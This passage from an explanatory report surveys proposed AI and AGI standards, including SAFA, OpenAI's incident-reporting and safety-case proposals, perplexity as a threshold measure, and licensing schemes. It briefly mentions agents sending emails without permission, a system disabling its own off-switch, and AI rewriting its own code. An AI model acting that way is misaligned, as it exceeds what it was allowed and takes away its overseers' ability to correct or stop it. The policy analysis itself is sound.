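The working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. SAFA had not settled on a definition of a frontier model. The companies did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could apply to them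 later if their models became capable enough. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that SAFA had launched.

### Common measurements and incident reports

In early September, after reports that its agents had misbehaved on the public internet, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for reporting misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo. In these incidents, an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory national rules that depend on what models can do. It also wanted shared ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

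OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, extended the request to other countries. It called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, with the US taking the lead. It came out days before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*.

A standard for incident reporting can be useful without a definition of AGI. Suppose two companies each have agents that tried to send 40 emails without permission, and safeguards stopped 38. If one company reports every attempt and the other reports only the emails that went out, the first will report 40 incidents and the second two. A regulator might think the first company's agents are 20 times worse. A shared rule on what to count would remove the difference without requiring anyone to decide how intelligent the agents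 are.

A week later OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for what developers should document, including their investigations of misalignment incidents. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. OpenAI wants such documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI systems behave in unexpected ways as they reach new levels of capability.

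#### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to an AI-assisted summary by the site ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each new threshold of capability. The first check would be of how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

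It suggested perplexity as one of the measures for deciding when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = (1 / P)^(1/N)

Here P is the probability the model gives the whole text, and N is the number of pieces it divides the text into. Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives a short phrase a probability of 1/16 and divides it into two pieces, its perplexity is 4.

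A second model might give the same phrase the same probability but divide it into four pieces. Its perplexity would be 2, so it would look better although it had predicted the phrase equally well. Developers can fix this by agreeing on the text and using the same count, such as the number of letters, for every model. The speech recognition teams made a similar agreement when they decided that "San Diego" was one word.

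A given perplexity is harder to interpret. Further training can make a model much better at using a computer without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a model could become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. This is a good reason to use other tests too, as OpenAI proposes. Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with people. A limit on capability "relative to people" would need a comparison across many abilities, which would bring back the disputes over which people to sample and how to weight each ability that make AGI hard to measure.

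### Calls for standards specific to AGI

A few proposals explicitly address AGI. One is *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, which Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, wrote soon after ChatGPT appeared. Glenn argues that ISO and IEEE had looked only at narrow AI, and that governments should agree on the conditions an AGI must meet before anyone builds one. He wants audit standards, licences and an international treaty to enforce them. The audits would have to be continuous, unlike a company's annual financial audit, because an AGI could keep rewriting its own code.

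Glenn needs a definition of AGI to say which systems require a licence. Under his definition, an AGI can solve new problems, search for information, learn from sensors and interview people, with goals set by humans. It can also rewrite its own code to become more intelligent. A developer could avoid the licence by building an equally capable system that cannot edit its code. A rule that applied to any system with certain dangerous abilities would be harder to avoid.

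Auditors could check some of the possible conditions on Glenn's list, but not yet others. An auditor can test whether a system can disable its own off-switch, at least in the situations the auditor thinks of. It is much less clear how to certify that a system can distinguish how people act from how they should act, since people disagree about the latter. Glenn presents the list as a starting point and wants experts to define each condition precisely enough for an outside audit.

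AGI Standard (2026) is a white paper by Mohammad Elmihamed, who founded an initiative of the same name. It proposes four layers of standards, covering the definition of AGI, its evaluation, its governance and the fair distribution of its benefits. Five groups would develop them. Elmihamed argues that voluntary promises by AI companies cannot replace binding international standards, and that the institutions must exist before AGI does. The paper is a founding plan for writing standards, and nobody can yet test a system for conformance with it.

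The proposals therefore depend on a definition of AGI to very different degrees:

| Proposal | What it would standardise | Does it need a definition of AGI? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE P3514 | Levels of capability for particular uses | No | Active project in July 2026 |
| IEEE P3426 | Tests of perception, thinking and learning | No, but it needs a list of abilities | Active project in July 2026 |
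| ISO/IEC 42102 | A taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities | No | Early project in December 2024 |
| Hassabis's standards body | Tests of specific risks | No, it uses benchmark thresholds | Proposal |
| SAFA | Safety practices, incident reports and auditors | No, but it needs a definition of "frontier model" | Planned |
| OpenAI's November proposal | Safety checks at capability thresholds | No, but it needs a comparison with people | Proposal |
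| Millennium Project | Audits and licences for AGI | Yes | Proposal |
| AGI Standard | Definition, tests and governance of AGI | Yes, and it plans to write one | White paper |

### The case for moving quickly

The argument for urgency is mostly about how long institutions take to act. Glenn estimated that an AGI treaty and a system to enforce it could take 10, 20 or more years, while some experts expected AGI within the same period. If they were right, governments that waited for AGI to arrive would start at least a decade too late. Dunietz reports that people involved in AI standards have repeatedly told NIST that they need some standards as soon as possible. The World Economic Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils* lists a briefing paper arguing that uncertainty about when AGI may emerge is delaying action.

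An urgent need for a test doesn't make the test valid. Even if a hospital urgently needed a test for a new disease, one that missed half the cases could do harm by reassuring infected people. A compulsory safety test for AI could do the same if a dangerous model passed it. Hassabis partly answers this by making his tests voluntary until they prove effective, but he doesn't explain who would decide that they had. The companies supplying the models would be poor judges, because a failed test could delay their products.

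Urgency is a better argument for standards that are useful even if the science is incomplete. An incident report records what happened, and researchers can reinterpret it once they understand the cause. Similarly, experts can look for mistakes in preparatory drafts like NIST's while no company has to comply with them. The World Economic Forum's council on AGI suggests that advances may appear in cybersecurity before benchmarks. If so, records of real attacks would be valuable even to people who disagree about what to call the systems involved.

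### The risk of protecting established companies

Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that tougher rules would require. If a safety review cost $20 million, for example, it would be a minor expense for Google but a fifth of a start-up's $100 million budget. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who may struggle to take part in writing its standards.

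Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier threshold and put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board. The exemption would protect most start-ups and universities, but a start-up would lose it once its model could compete with those of the largest companies. Fees that rise with revenue and published tests of ordinary abilities would help at that point, though tests that a developer could train for would still have to be secret.

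Control of the thresholds matters more if companies need approval to enter the market. Under the plan reported in September, SAFA would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment, and its three founders would be competitors of the companies it might later assess. Even if officials chose a threshold for safety reasons, they would find it hard to convince a rival that they had. NIST's plan recommends an open process with many kinds of participants, partly so that people affected by a standard can object while it is still a draft.

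The opponents of new oversight have commercial interests too. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Meta competes with the three companies, and Nvidia would sell chips more slowly if safety checks delayed developers' work. The worry about barriers to entry may still be right, but these interests are a reason to judge it by the details of the plan.

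### The risk of relying on weak science

The other main objection is that early rules could officially endorse poor measurements. The Institute for Security and Technology raises this objection to a framework for national regulation that OpenAI published in June 2026. It finds that the framework describes the legal structure, especially how it would override state laws, much more fully than the measurements, thresholds and independent assessors the system would depend on.

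Companies can reply that a standard can change as measurements improve. Hassabis's proposal for regular updates takes this approach sensibly, and it would stop developers from relying on tests that have become too easy. But frequent changes make results harder to compare. If the body replaced its hacking test in June, a score of 70% in July might mean more or less danger than 70% in May. The body could reduce this problem by running both tests on the same models for a while, as long as it kept access to the older models.

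Updating also helps only if the parts of a regulatory system take effect in a safe order. If a national law cancelled state rules immediately but left the tests for later, people could lose existing protections and go years without adequate replacements. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until a national test existed to replace it and independent assessors had shown they could use that test.
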